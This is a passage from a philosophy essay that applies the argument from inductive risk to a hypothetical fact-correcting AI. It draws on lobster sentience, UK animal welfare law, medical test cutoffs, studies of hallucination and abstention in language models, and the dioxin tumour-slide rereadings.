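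Setting W and M equal gives a threshold of 0.5, which looks impartial but rests on a moral claim if the costs are practical. The claim is that troubling a cook for no reason is exactly as bad as leaving a lobster to boil in pain, which is not especially plausible. The costs could instead be purely epistemic, with every false belief counting as one unit of harm whatever it is about. Kaivanto and Steel mention that some epistemologists have argued that cost functions can work this way. This would rescue Levi's position, but it would also treat a mistake about the colour of lobsters as no less serious than a mistake about their pain.

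Values matter less when the evidence is nearly conclusive. At p = 0.99, the AI should correct the user unless a wrong correction would be more than 99 times as bad as a missed one, so people with very different values would agree on correcting most errors about well-established facts. Rudner's argument matters most for claims with intermediate probabilities, arguably including the claim that lobsters feel pain.

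The formula has a flaw when the threshold falls below one half. Suppose the evidence made lobster pain only 30% likely. With a threshold of 0.2, the AI would still tell the cook that lobsters feel pain, even though it thought the cook was probably right. That would be dishonest, no matter how much the lobster stood to gain. A low threshold can justify treating lobsters as if they feel pain, but stating that they do should at least require a probability above one half. This requirement still allows higher thresholds, such as the 0.8 in the example.

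### How strong the evidence on lobsters is

The LSE team assessed sentience with eight criteria. For each group of animals, they stated how confident they were that the animals met each criterion, on a scale from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". Their results for clawed lobsters and crayfish, and for true crabs, were:

| Criterion | Lobsters and crayfish | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that detect harmful stimuli such as extreme heat | High | High |
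| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways linking those receptors to those brain regions | Low | Low |
| 4. Reactions to harm that painkillers, anaesthetics or similar substances in the body alter | Very high | Very high |
| 5. Flexible trade-offs between avoiding a threat and gaining a reward | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Low | Very high |
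| 7. Learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it | Medium | High |
| 8. Seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | Very low | Very low |

No single criterion proves sentience. For example, an animal with no feelings could easily have receptors that detect heat. "High confidence" meant the evidence had convinced the team, though there was still room for reasonable doubt. "Low confidence" meant the evidence was thin or poor, not that the animal probably failed the criterion.

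To grade the evidence overall, the team counted the criteria on which they had high or very high confidence. Seven or more made the evidence "very strong", five or more "strong", and three or more "substantial". The team rated the evidence "very strong" for octopuses, "strong" for true crabs and "substantial" for lobsters. The "strong and diverse evidence" they reported in The Conversation matches the review's grade for crabs but is one grade higher than its grade for lobsters.

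The team called the grading scheme approximate, and it doesn't include a probability that an animal meeting three criteria is sentient. One careful reader could put the probability for lobsters at 0.6 and another at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, they would give the cook different answers even if they agreed completely about how bad each kind of error would be.

The team nevertheless recommended that British animal welfare law treat all decapods as sentient, including spiny lobsters, for which it had high confidence on only two criteria, and penaeid shrimps, for which it had high confidence on only one. Their reasons were partly scientific, since biologists had hardly studied some of these animals and the law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few laboratory species. But they also considered the consequences of error. They wrote that nobody can prove invertebrate sentience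 beyond reasonable doubt, but "that level of proof is too much to demand in this ...", because the risks to the animals' welfare are severe. This reasoning is an example of Rudner's fourth premise. But they added that people should not assume sentience in animals that researchers have studied repeatedly and carefully without finding convincing evidence.

Nicola Clayton, a Cambridge professor of comparative cognition, points out in the foreword that researchers in her field try to rule out simpler explanations of an animal's behavior, while animal welfare researchers ask whether the animal might be able to suffer. If a crab guards a wound, the first group could consider pain unproven while the second sees a reason for care. An AI that tried to follow the scientific standard of evidence would therefore have to choose between the two fields' standards.

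### What British law did with the evidence

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 lets ministers extend its protection to new animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. The Act sets no numerical threshold for how strong that evidence must be. The LSE team advised the government to consider the condition met.

The government first acted through a different law. According to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), the government announced in November 2021 that it would add decapods and cephalopods to the bill that became the 2022 Sentience Act. Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, responded to LSE's review by saying that "the science is now clear" that these animals can feel pain. By presenting the question as settled, he went further than the review, which had concluded more cautiously that the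 evidence was good enough to act on.

The law on killing animals affects cooks more directly. In England and Wales, it is an offence to cause an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering while killing it. UK Human Rights Blog reports that boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster, whereas a competent person can split one lengthwise in ten seconds or less. The Animal Law Foundation argued that the suffering is therefore avoidable and live boiling is already illegal. According to Restaurant Online, the foundation told Defra, the department responsible, that it would go to court if necessary.

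In December 2025 the government published Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025). According to the *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) from SAGB, the shellfish industry's trade association, the strategy promised guidance on lawful killing methods that would make clear that live boiling is not acceptable. SAGB criticises the government for not telling businesses or consumers before then what the rules meant in practice. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* stresses that the plan reflected existing policy and did not change the law.

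The government recognised lobsters as sentient in the same month as the review, but took about four more years to say that nobody should boil them alive. Rudner's argument would explain this if officials wanted stronger evidence for the step that would do more harm if it were mistaken. Wrongly recognising sentience would do little harm, since the Sentience Act mainly requires the government to consider animals when it makes policy, while wrongly outlawing a cooking method would cost restaurants money. But the delay could equally reflect inertia, and the threat of legal action may have ended it. Both explanations fit the delay, so it can't show how harmful officials thought each mistake would be.

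### The costs behind a 5% significance level

Kaivanto and Steel restate Rudner's argument in terms of signal detection theory, a framework that doctors and engineers use to set cutoffs. On a blood test for a disease, sick people tend to score higher than healthy people, but the two groups' scores overlap. A doctor chooses a cutoff and diagnoses everyone who scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more sick people but also misdiagnoses more healthy people.

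The best cutoff depends on how common the disease is and on the costs of the two errors. It is the score at which

(how many times likelier the score is in a sick person than in a healthy one) = (number of healthy people per sick person) × (W / M)

Here W is how much worse it is to diagnose a healthy person than to clear them, and M is how much worse it is to miss a sick person than to diagnose them. This is the earlier rule with p split into its parts. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient is sick, p / (1 − p), equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely the score is in a sick person than in a healthy one. Those odds exceed W / M exactly when p exceeds W / (W + M).

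Doctors have sometimes used dollar costs in the formula. Kaivanto and Steel discuss a 1991 study of lead poisoning that counted medical costs and lost human capital. In that study, a false diagnosis cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, and a missed case cost $1,798 more than a correct diagnosis. The threshold is therefore 105 / (105 + 1,798), or about 5.5%. A doctor who accepted those costs should diagnose lead poisoning whenever its probability is above 5.5%, even if the patient very probably doesn't have it.

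The best cutoff also depends heavily on how common the disease is, which Kaivanto and Steel complain that philosophers have neglected. For a tuberculosis test, they kept the weight given to each kind of error fixed and changed only the country. At the best cutoff, the test wrongly flagged about 2% of healthy people in the United States, where the disease was rare, about 10% in Romania and 78% in Zambia's Lusaka province. A strict cutoff may therefore reflect the rarity of the disease rather than a fear of false alarms.

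The calculation can also be run in reverse, to find how bad a false alarm would have to be, compared with a missed discovery, to justify a given threshold. Many sciences use a 5% significance level, which means that if there is no effect, the test will report one 5% of the time. Kaivanto and Steel consider a fairly good test, with the two curves two standard deviations apart. A score exactly at the 5% cutoff is 3.63 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, so the cutoff is justified only if the number of false hypotheses per true one, multiplied by W / M, equals 3.63. If a field tests one false hypothesis for every true one, a false alarm must therefore be 3.63 times as bad as a missed discovery. If it tests two false ones for every true one, a false alarm must be about 1.8 times as bad. If it tests ten, a missed discovery must be nearly three times as bad as a false alarm.

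Kaivanto and Steel don't claim that scientists adopted the 5% level because they believed any of this. Such levels became customary "without any rigid theoretical justification", according to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes. The recovered costs would make the convention reasonable, whether or not anyone had them in mind.

Nobody can carry out the full calculation for lobster pain. To draw the two curves for a disease, researchers need patients whose true condition they know, sometimes from a post-mortem, and they have no comparable set of animals known to be sentient or not sentient. But the backwards calculation could help audit an AI. Suppose testers found that a model contradicts users about food poisoning once it is 60% sure they are wrong, but about animal pain only once it is 90% sure. The model would be acting as if a wrong correction were 1.5 times as bad as a missed one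 for food poisoning, and nine times as bad for animal pain. Its developers may never have chosen either ratio, but testers could ask them to justify both.

### Confidence targets for language models

Language model developers face the same trade-off when they try to reduce hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to how developers score their models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Since guessing can't lower the score, a model does best by answering every question. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher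 on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns it q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) points on average. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. This rule is the earlier threshold formula with M set to 1 (the point that the model gives up by not answering) and W set to the penalty.

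Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stated target rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues report that all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering. The models overestimated how likely they were to be right.

Newer work measures the tradeoff between avoiding errors and leaving questions unanswered. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, rate their confidence in the information a question required before they answered it. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for fact correction. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and gave wrong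 answers to 8.9%, compared with 13.1% when they had to answer every question.

But in about two-thirds of the abstentions, the models withheld an answer that would have been right. They lost roughly 2.2 right answers for every wrong one they avoided, so the caution was worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 2.2 times as bad as a missing right one. Şenol also warns that the models' confidence scores are not true probabilities. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 barely changed how many questions they answered, so a developer who chose 0.8 on moral grounds would have got little more caution than at 0.5.

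*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses that weakness by calibrating the threshold on questions with known answers. The system uses one language model to judge whether another's answer is correct. If the judging model is unsure, it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. With high probability, the method keeps the error rate among its verdicts below a level the user chooses. However, the calibration questions must be similar to the ones being judged and have checked answers, and such questions exist for trivia but not for animal sentience.

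### Who sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues call the real usefulness of an answer "context specific and subjective". In an earlier version of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, they concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a wrong answer, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They therefore allow test designers to choose thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". This is fine for testing whether a model can adapt to any threshold it is given. But if an AI used an arbitrary threshold in a conversation with a cook about lobsters, whether the cook heard about the evidence would be arbitrary too.

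A fact-correcting AI is meant to work from the user's principles, so the user is the natural person to ask how bad each possible mistake would be. A cook can say how bad it would be to boil lobsters alive if they felt pain, even without believing that they do. In a YouGov poll reported by Restaurant Online, almost 80% of British people said it was unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals experience pain. An AI could ask each user a similar question, ask how bad it would be to change cooking methods needlessly, and use the answers to set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

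Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and few would sit through such an interview. Those who did could protect a convenient belief by demanding near-certainty before the AI contradicts it. Mistakes can also harm others besides the user. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether the cutoff in a medical test reflects the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the insurer. If the cook's threshold is too high, the harm falls on the lobsters, which can't state a threshold of their own.

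Developers could set the threshold instead. They would at least have to defend it in public, but one company's view of how bad various errors are would apply to everyone who used its AI. They could also let the model judge the stakes in each conversation. It would presumably do so well in ordinary cases, where people broadly agree about what matters. But people have written much more about the price of lobster than about what lobsters experience, and the model would rely on what it had learned from such writing to judge which harms are serious.

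A single threshold would fit some questions badly, though it would spare everyone these choices. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong correction counts as nine times as bad as a missed one, whatever the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. The harm done by errors on moral questions varies at least as much. In 1927, many experts held that "feeble-mindedness" was hereditary. A fact-correcting AI that relied on them might have been 70% sure that a user who denied this was wrong. With a threshold of 0.6, it would have corrected the user and so lent support to the sterilization of women like Carrie Buck.

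The same threshold of 0.6 seems reasonable, perhaps even too cautious, for telling a cook that lobsters feel pain. To use a much higher threshold for heredity, the AI would have to take into account that needlessly sterilizing a woman is far worse than needlessly splitting a lobster. Almost everyone today would agree, but the AI could not have learned this from evidence about heredity or lobsters.

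## Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

An AI could avoid choosing an evidential threshold by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. It would tell the cook that there is, say, a 60% chance that lobsters feel pain, and the cook would decide whether that is enough to change how the kitchen kills them. This would leave the value judgment to the user, which is the aim of the fact-correcting proposal.

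Reporting probabilities also fixes the flaw in the threshold formula, which could lead the AI to assert something it thought was probably false. Saying "There is about a 30% chance that lobsters feel pain" is honest, and it is useful to anyone who cares enough about lobsters to act on a 30% chance.

### One vaccine, two patients

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) proposed this arrangement for scientists in reply to Rudner. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A vet inoculating a pet monkey might reasonably treat the batch as safe, while a doctor inoculating a child might reasonably ask for more evidence. Neither verdict suits both of them, because accepting the hypothesis is too hasty for the child and rejecting it is too strict for the monkey. Always using the strictest standard that anyone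 needs would be too strict for everyone else.

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgments. But nobody can make those judgments well for a hypothesis with many uses, so Jeffrey concluded that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. The scientist can give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or do the extra work of deciding separately for each.

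People also rely on the claim "Lobsters feel pain" for many different decisions. A cook may use it when deciding to kill a lobster with a knife instead of boiling it alive, a minister when drafting a law, and a biologist when planning an experiment. A mistake would have different consequences for each of them, so an AI that gives all three the same verdict will serve at least one of them badly.

Jeffrey admitted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are. An AI that followed the proposal strictly would have to say that live lobsters are very probably not bright red. That would be tedious but harmless, and a sensible developer would let the AI drop "very probably" when hardly any doubt remains.

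### Whether a probability is a verdict too

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. The argument from inductive risk therefore applies to it too.

Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain what a scientist is doing when reporting a probability. Jeffrey conceded that this difficulty and others "may be fatal" to the probabilistic view of science, but argued that even if they were, it wouldn't follow that scientists accept hypotheses.

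Jeffrey has the better argument about belief, because being fairly confident is a state of mind that people can be in without having a theory about it. In one of the paper's examples, someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as not. This person will take some bets and refuse others, and may skate, without ever considering the proposition "my degree of belief is 80%", let alone accepting it.

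Uncertainty about the probability need not lead to a regress either, because it can be included in the probability itself, as MacGillivray (2019) points out in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. If an AI thinks it equally likely that the right figure for lobsters is 40% or 80%, its overall figure is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. That 60% is less secure than a 60% based on hundreds of decisive experiments, but the AI can add how much it expects new data to change the figure. According to MacGillivray, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already describes its confidence this way.

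Rudner's reply is stronger against an AI that reports its probabilities to people. The AI has to stop looking for evidence before it reports a figure, and when it should stop depends partly on how much harm a wrong figure would do. But a wrong figure usually does less harm than a wrong verdict. If the AI says 60% when a more careful reading would support 65%, it misleads only the cooks whose thresholds lie between the two figures. If it had said that lobsters feel pain, it could have misled every cook who wanted more than 65%. Reporting probabilities therefore reduces Rudner's problem considerably but doesn't eliminate it.

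### Believing, acting and hedging

Isaac Levi tried to separate two meanings of "accepting a hypothesis": deciding how to act and deciding what to believe. How to act depends on what is at stake, as Rudner said, but what to believe need not. A person can believe that the ice will hold and still stay off it because drowning would be so bad. Levi's ideal inquirer wants only the truth, doesn't hope for one answer over another, and counts no error as more serious than any other. When the evidence falls short, this inquirer suspends judgment, which isn't an error. On this view, a scientist who demands stronger evidence is being more cautious about belief and needn't have any view about drugs or lobsters.

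This is a reasonable account of how an AI could form beliefs, but a fact-correcting AI also has to decide what to tell people. Telling a cook that lobsters feel pain is an act that may change what the cook does that evening. Even if the AI settled its beliefs in Levi's way, without considering the cook or the lobster, it would still have to decide whether the belief was secure enough to pass on. A defender of the AI also can't use both Levi's position and Jeffrey's, because Levi thinks scientists should settle on answers and Jeffrey thinks they should stop at probabilities.

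In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz suggested that scientists can stay value-free by hedging their claims, adding qualifications and stating uncertainties until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. They then don't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong, because there is almost no chance that they are. Betz wanted to respect the people who rely on science to pursue their own aims. In a passage that Dressel quotes in *Inductive risk*, Betz warned that personal autonomy would be in danger if scientific findings were "soaked with moral assumptions". Users of a fact-correcting AI have the same interest in getting facts that don't depend on the developer's moral assumptions.

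The claim "Lobsters feel pain" could easily be wrong. "The probability that lobsters feel pain is between 50% and 90%" is safer. "A 2021 review of over 300 studies rated the evidence for lobsters as substantial" is beyond reasonable doubt, since anyone can look up the review. Each claim is less likely to be wrong than the one before, but it also leaves the cook with more to work out about whether lobsters feel pain, which is what the cook wanted to know.

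Betz is right that an AI can nearly always find something safe to say, but that doesn't settle how cautious its claims should be. A range from 1% to 99% is very safe but worthless. A narrower range will sometimes miss the truth but will help more people decide, so the AI must weigh the harm of misleading some users against the harm of leaving others unable to decide. It could follow a purely epistemic rule, such as always giving the range it is 95% sure of. That would be a respectable convention, but for a hard question the range might be too wide to help the cook much.

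### The rat liver slides

Jeffrey, Levi and Betz all start from the point where a scientist has the evidence and must decide what to make of it. The strongest objection to starting there comes from Douglas (2000). *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* examines how scientists produce the evidence, using the example of research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

In a study published in 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats a dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their livers under a microscope. Regulators relied heavily on the results. In 1980 Robert Squire reread the slides from the female rats for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 seven pathologists read them a third time at the request of the paper industry. The table shows how many rats with liver tumours each reading found, with doses in nanograms per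 kilogram of body weight per day.

| Dose | 1978 (Dow) | 1980 (for the EPA) | 1990 (for the paper industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

To estimate how many tumours the dioxin caused, a regulator subtracts the control rate from the rate in the dosed rats. At the middle dose of 10 nanograms, the difference is about 30 percentage points using the 1978 counts, 35 using the 1980 counts and 16 using the 1990 counts. Someone who used the 1990 counts would think the chemical was about half as dangerous as they would if they used either earlier set. Douglas reports that the 1990 reading led Maine to relax its rules.

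The readings differ because many abnormal patches of liver are hard to classify. By 1990 pathologists had a new classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, yet the seven experts still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline patch harmless will miss some real tumours, and the public may get too little protection, while one who calls them all tumours will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences ought to weigh them, and that doing so requires non-epistemic values.

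The usual remedy is blinding, which means not telling the pathologists which dose each rat received. Any bias towards or away from finding tumours would then affect all the groups equally. But the two higher doses also caused toxic liver damage visible under the microscope. In the 1990 reading, 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at the middle dose and all 18 at the highest dose showed this damage. The borderline cases were concentrated in the same groups, so the pathologists could tell which slides mattered most.

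These counts show that someone has to make judgments before there is any number to compute with, and that those judgments can halve the result. They don't prove that values changed what anyone saw, even though the reading for the paper industry found the fewest tumours and the one for the regulator found the most. The new classification system could explain much of the drop, and Dow's own toxicologists, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate, found far more tumours than the 1990 group.

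Reporting probabilities doesn't help much here, and in one way it makes things worse. All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the control group, so a scientist who gave only the verdict "large doses of this dioxin cause liver tumours in rats" would have said the same thing each time. But the sizes of the risks changed between readings, so a report that gave those sizes instead would have depended more on how someone classified the borderline slides.

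Douglas finds a further judgment in how the counts are interpreted. In none of the readings did the lowest dose produce more tumours than no dose at all. Small doses may be safe, or the experiment may have been too small to show the harm. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have on average half an extra case, which nobody could detect. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States. A bigger experiment would help, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

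An AI that reads the published papers on animal pain is in a similar position to those regulators. When an injured crustacean rubs its wound, an observer has to record the rubbing as either wound-tending or a reflex. Observers have already made thousands of such choices before the AI computes a probability, and the papers usually report only the totals.

### Carrying the doubt forward

In 2021 the philosopher Tobias Henschen defended Jeffrey and Levi against Douglas, building on work by Gerhard Schurz. Henschen accepts that scientists can make mistakes at every stage, but argues that the risks from the early stages all become part of the final hypothesis's total uncertainty, which scientists can report. A pathologist who doesn't know how to classify the borderline slides can count the tumours twice, first including all of those slides and then including none. The true number lies between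 the two totals, and the pathologist hasn't had to favour either industry or the public.

Henschen uses the same idea against Rudner's regress. A toxicologist can ask how probable it is that dioxin causes cancer, then how probable it is that the statistical assumptions hold, and then how probable it is that the pathologists read the slides correctly. The regress usually stops after two or three steps because there is nothing further to ask, and the toxicologist never has to accept anything.

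MacGillivray describes a similar strategy in risk assessment. Instead of picking one model or one value for an uncertain quantity, analysts can try several and show how much the answer changes. Politicians or the public then apply their values openly when they decide what to do. MacGillivray also reports the worry that scientists who pick just one are deciding for everyone else which errors are worse, without any obvious authority to do so.

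This is a good answer to Douglas where it is practical for scientists. Regulators could have received all three readings of the slides, which put the excess risk at the middle dose between 16 and 35 percentage points. But a pathologist still has to decide which slides count as borderline, and a broad definition could make the range too wide to use. An AI can also report only the doubts that the original researchers wrote down. If a paper on lobsters doesn't mention that half the observations were ambiguous, the AI can't count them both ways.

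Henschen also proposes that scientists who do want to reach conclusions, and who seek only the truth, start from the hypothesis that dioxins don't cause cancer. They should treat borderline slides as harmless and abandon the hypothesis only on strong evidence, because a false discovery would mislead later researchers. This seems to favour industry, but Henschen replies that a scientist who lacks strong evidence merely suspends judgment, which leaves regulators free to act. Henschen adds that the same caution protects the public in drug trials, because it stops companies from claiming too soon that a drug is worth its risks.

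Henschen's advice works better for scientists who inform regulators than for an AI that informs a cook. Regulators can act on dioxin while scientists suspend judgment. But if an AI follows the advice and tells a cook that nobody has established whether lobsters feel pain, no regulator is involved in the decision, and the cook will probably take the answer as permission to carry on.

Dressel judges between the two camps by imagining a perfectly rational scientist who chooses how much weight to give to scientific aims and how much to everything else. Because this scientist could give all the weight to scientific aims, the argument from inductive risk doesn't show that scientists must use moral values. Dressel thinks it does better at showing that they sometimes should. A developer could likewise build an AI that ignored how its mistakes affect lobsters. The developer would still face the moral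 question of whether to build it that way, even if the AI never had to answer a moral question itself.

### Reliability as a standard

In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value freedom without giving up verdicts. Rudner and Douglas argue that science alone can't determine how much evidence is enough, so any threshold is arbitrary unless moral values set it. Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that this is an old problem for anyone who thinks people can know things without being certain. There is no exact point at which evidence becomes sufficient, but some evidence clearly is, just as some men are clearly bald though baldness has no exact starting point.

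They hold that a scientific claim is justified by the reliability of the procedure behind it. A laboratory that fixes its standard in advance and keeps to it will make errors at a known rate over many experiments, and other laboratories will catch some of them. An earlier draft, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, adds that a significance test settles only whether a particular experiment found an effect. Scientists accept a broader claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, after several methods have ruled out the alternatives.

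They also argue that bringing in social values doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Someone has to choose which values to use and how much weight to give them, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about evidence. This is a fair point against Rudner. The choice between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 for lobster pain is still arbitrary, because it now depends on a moral disagreement between the two people who wanted them.

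Reliability gives an AI a standard that its developers could publish and defend, but an AI can be unreliable in two ways, by correcting users who are right and by missing errors. Suppose half of all users who make a claim are mistaken. Version A of the AI wrongly corrects 2% of the users who are right and misses 40% of the errors. Version B wrongly corrects 10% of the users who are right and misses 10% of the errors. Overall, A goes wrong in 21% of cases and B in 10%, which is a good, non-arbitrary epistemic reason to prefer B. Yet someone who thinks it far worse to correct a user wrongly than to miss an error could still prefer A, and pointing to the overall error rate won't change their mind.

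Nobody can measure how often the AI's claims about animal pain turn out to be true, so people would have to judge its probabilities on that subject by its record on questions with known answers, such as the names of capital cities. That is reasonable only if its probabilities are about as reliable for animal minds as for those questions.

Another, narrower defense of objectivity is Hoyningen-Huene's *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, which argues that value judgments about error don't threaten objectivity because they don't lower the thresholds that science requires. Values could still raise a threshold on this view. The view also fits the rule that an AI should never assert what it thinks is probably false, however much good the assertion might do.

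### One standard for many users

Unlike Jeffrey's scientist, an AI talks to each user separately, so it could take Jeffrey's second option and decide case by case, using one standard of proof for the doctor and another for the vet. The philosopher Stephen John argues against doing this in public communication. If experts adjusted their standard to what they thought was at stake, listeners wouldn't know how much evidence supported an assertion. John therefore favours fixed standards for public claims. He wants them to be high because a claim that meets a very high standard is good enough for nearly every listener, whatever they value.

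John was writing about scientists who address a mixed audience all at once. An AI with many users talks to them one at a time, but they are still a mixed audience because they compare answers and pass them on. Suppose the AI guesses that one of two cooks in the same kitchen cares about animals, and tells her that lobsters feel pain. It guesses that the other cook doesn't care, and says nothing about it. When the cooks compare what it told them, neither can tell whether the AI has evidence that lobsters feel pain or was just telling each of them what suited their values.

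A high fixed standard also fails people who would act on lower probabilities. If the AI asserts only what is at least 95% likely, someone who would stun a lobster on a 20% chance of pain learns nothing from it. The AI could instead state a claim flatly when it meets the public standard and give a probability when it doesn't. Everyone would know what a flat statement meant, and people with lower thresholds would still have information to act on.

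That combination is probably the best policy available to a fact-correcting AI. It still rests on a moral value, because John defends a high standard as fair to listeners with different values. But fairness is much less partisan than a view about lobsters, and people on both sides of the argument over boiling them could accept it.

### A 60% chance of pain

If the AI reports a probability, it doesn't need to know how bad the cook thinks each mistake would be. It can still help the cook reason from that probability, as Schurz suggests for earthquakes. A seismologist who sees a 5% chance of a serious earthquake can, rather than declare the area safe, tell residents to leave if being at home in one would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily.

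The threshold formula can be rearranged to give similar advice to a cook. Changing methods is worthwhile if boiling a lobster that feels pain would be more than (1 − p) / p times as bad as changing unnecessarily. At p = 0.6, that is 0.4 / 0.6, or about two-thirds. The cook judges how bad one mistake is relative to the other, and the AI takes no side.

To arrive at 60%, the AI must first choose which evidence to count. The LSE team had very high confidence that true crabs protect their wounds flexibly but low confidence that lobsters do. The AI's probability will be higher if it treats crabs as a guide to lobsters than if it counts only experiments on lobsters. Biologists can argue about which approach is better, but the review contains no rule for choosing.

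The AI also needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns before looking at the evidence. Suppose the evidence is six times as likely if lobsters feel pain as if they don't. An AI that starts at 20% has prior odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 4, or 60%. An AI that starts at 50% has prior odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by six gives 6 to 1, or about 86%. Both have read the same studies and reasoned correctly. The first may have started low because lobsters are only distantly related to any animal that certainly feels pain, and the second may have started at 50% because it didn't know either way.

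Choosing a prior isn't automatically a moral judgment, since two biologists could disagree about it for purely scientific reasons. But when the science doesn't settle the choice, something else has to. Jeffrey noticed this in a footnote about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to make probability a matter of logic. Even Carnap had to choose among functions for turning evidence into probabilities, and he called the choice a practical decision. Dressel adds that values can also affect a probability by shaping the question it answers. The chance that a climate model predicts "impacts" correctly depends on which goods people think are worth protecting. Similarly, the chance that lobsters feel "pain" depends on what the word means, since they are more likely to feel something unpleasant than to suffer as a burned person does.

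An honest AI could report both 60% and 86% and explain where they come from, but few cooks would welcome that answer. If it reduces the two figures to "about 70%", a cook who would change methods at 80% will keep boiling, though the full range might have made that cook hesitate. Expressing the probability in words or as a frequency can also change how people respond.

Finally, the AI has to decide whether to mention a risk at all. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so it can't mention every possible harm. Suppose the chance that mussels feel pain is only 5%. A pot might hold one lobster or fifty mussels, so one cook has a 60% chance of boiling one animal in pain, and another has a 5% chance of boiling fifty. An AI that mentions the risk only to the cook with the lobster, as most people would expect, treats the second risk as less worth a cook's attention than the first, even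 if it computed both probabilities perfectly.

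## Wording a fact: loaded terms, categories and numbers

"There is a 60% chance that lobsters feel pain" and "There is a 40% chance that lobsters feel no pain" express the same estimate, but a cook who reads the first may worry more than one who reads the second. An AI has to pick one wording or give both. This is a choice of framing, meaning how someone words a fact or sets it in context, rather than the fact itself. Both sentences use fairly plain words, but many of the words for killing animals are much more loaded.

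### Words that describe and judge at once

Suppose a user says that boiling lobsters alive isn't cruel because it kills them instantly. The AI can correct the claim that they die instantly. If it adds that boiling is therefore cruel, it seems to go beyond the facts.

"Cruel" is a thick term, a word that both describes and evaluates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have studied such words since the mid-twentieth century, partly because they bear on whether facts and values can be separated. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that facts and values can't be separated. If a parent asks about a child's teacher and someone answers "He is very cruel", the speaker has criticized him both as a teacher and as a man, without having to say so. But a historian can also use the word to explain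 events, for example by writing that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions.

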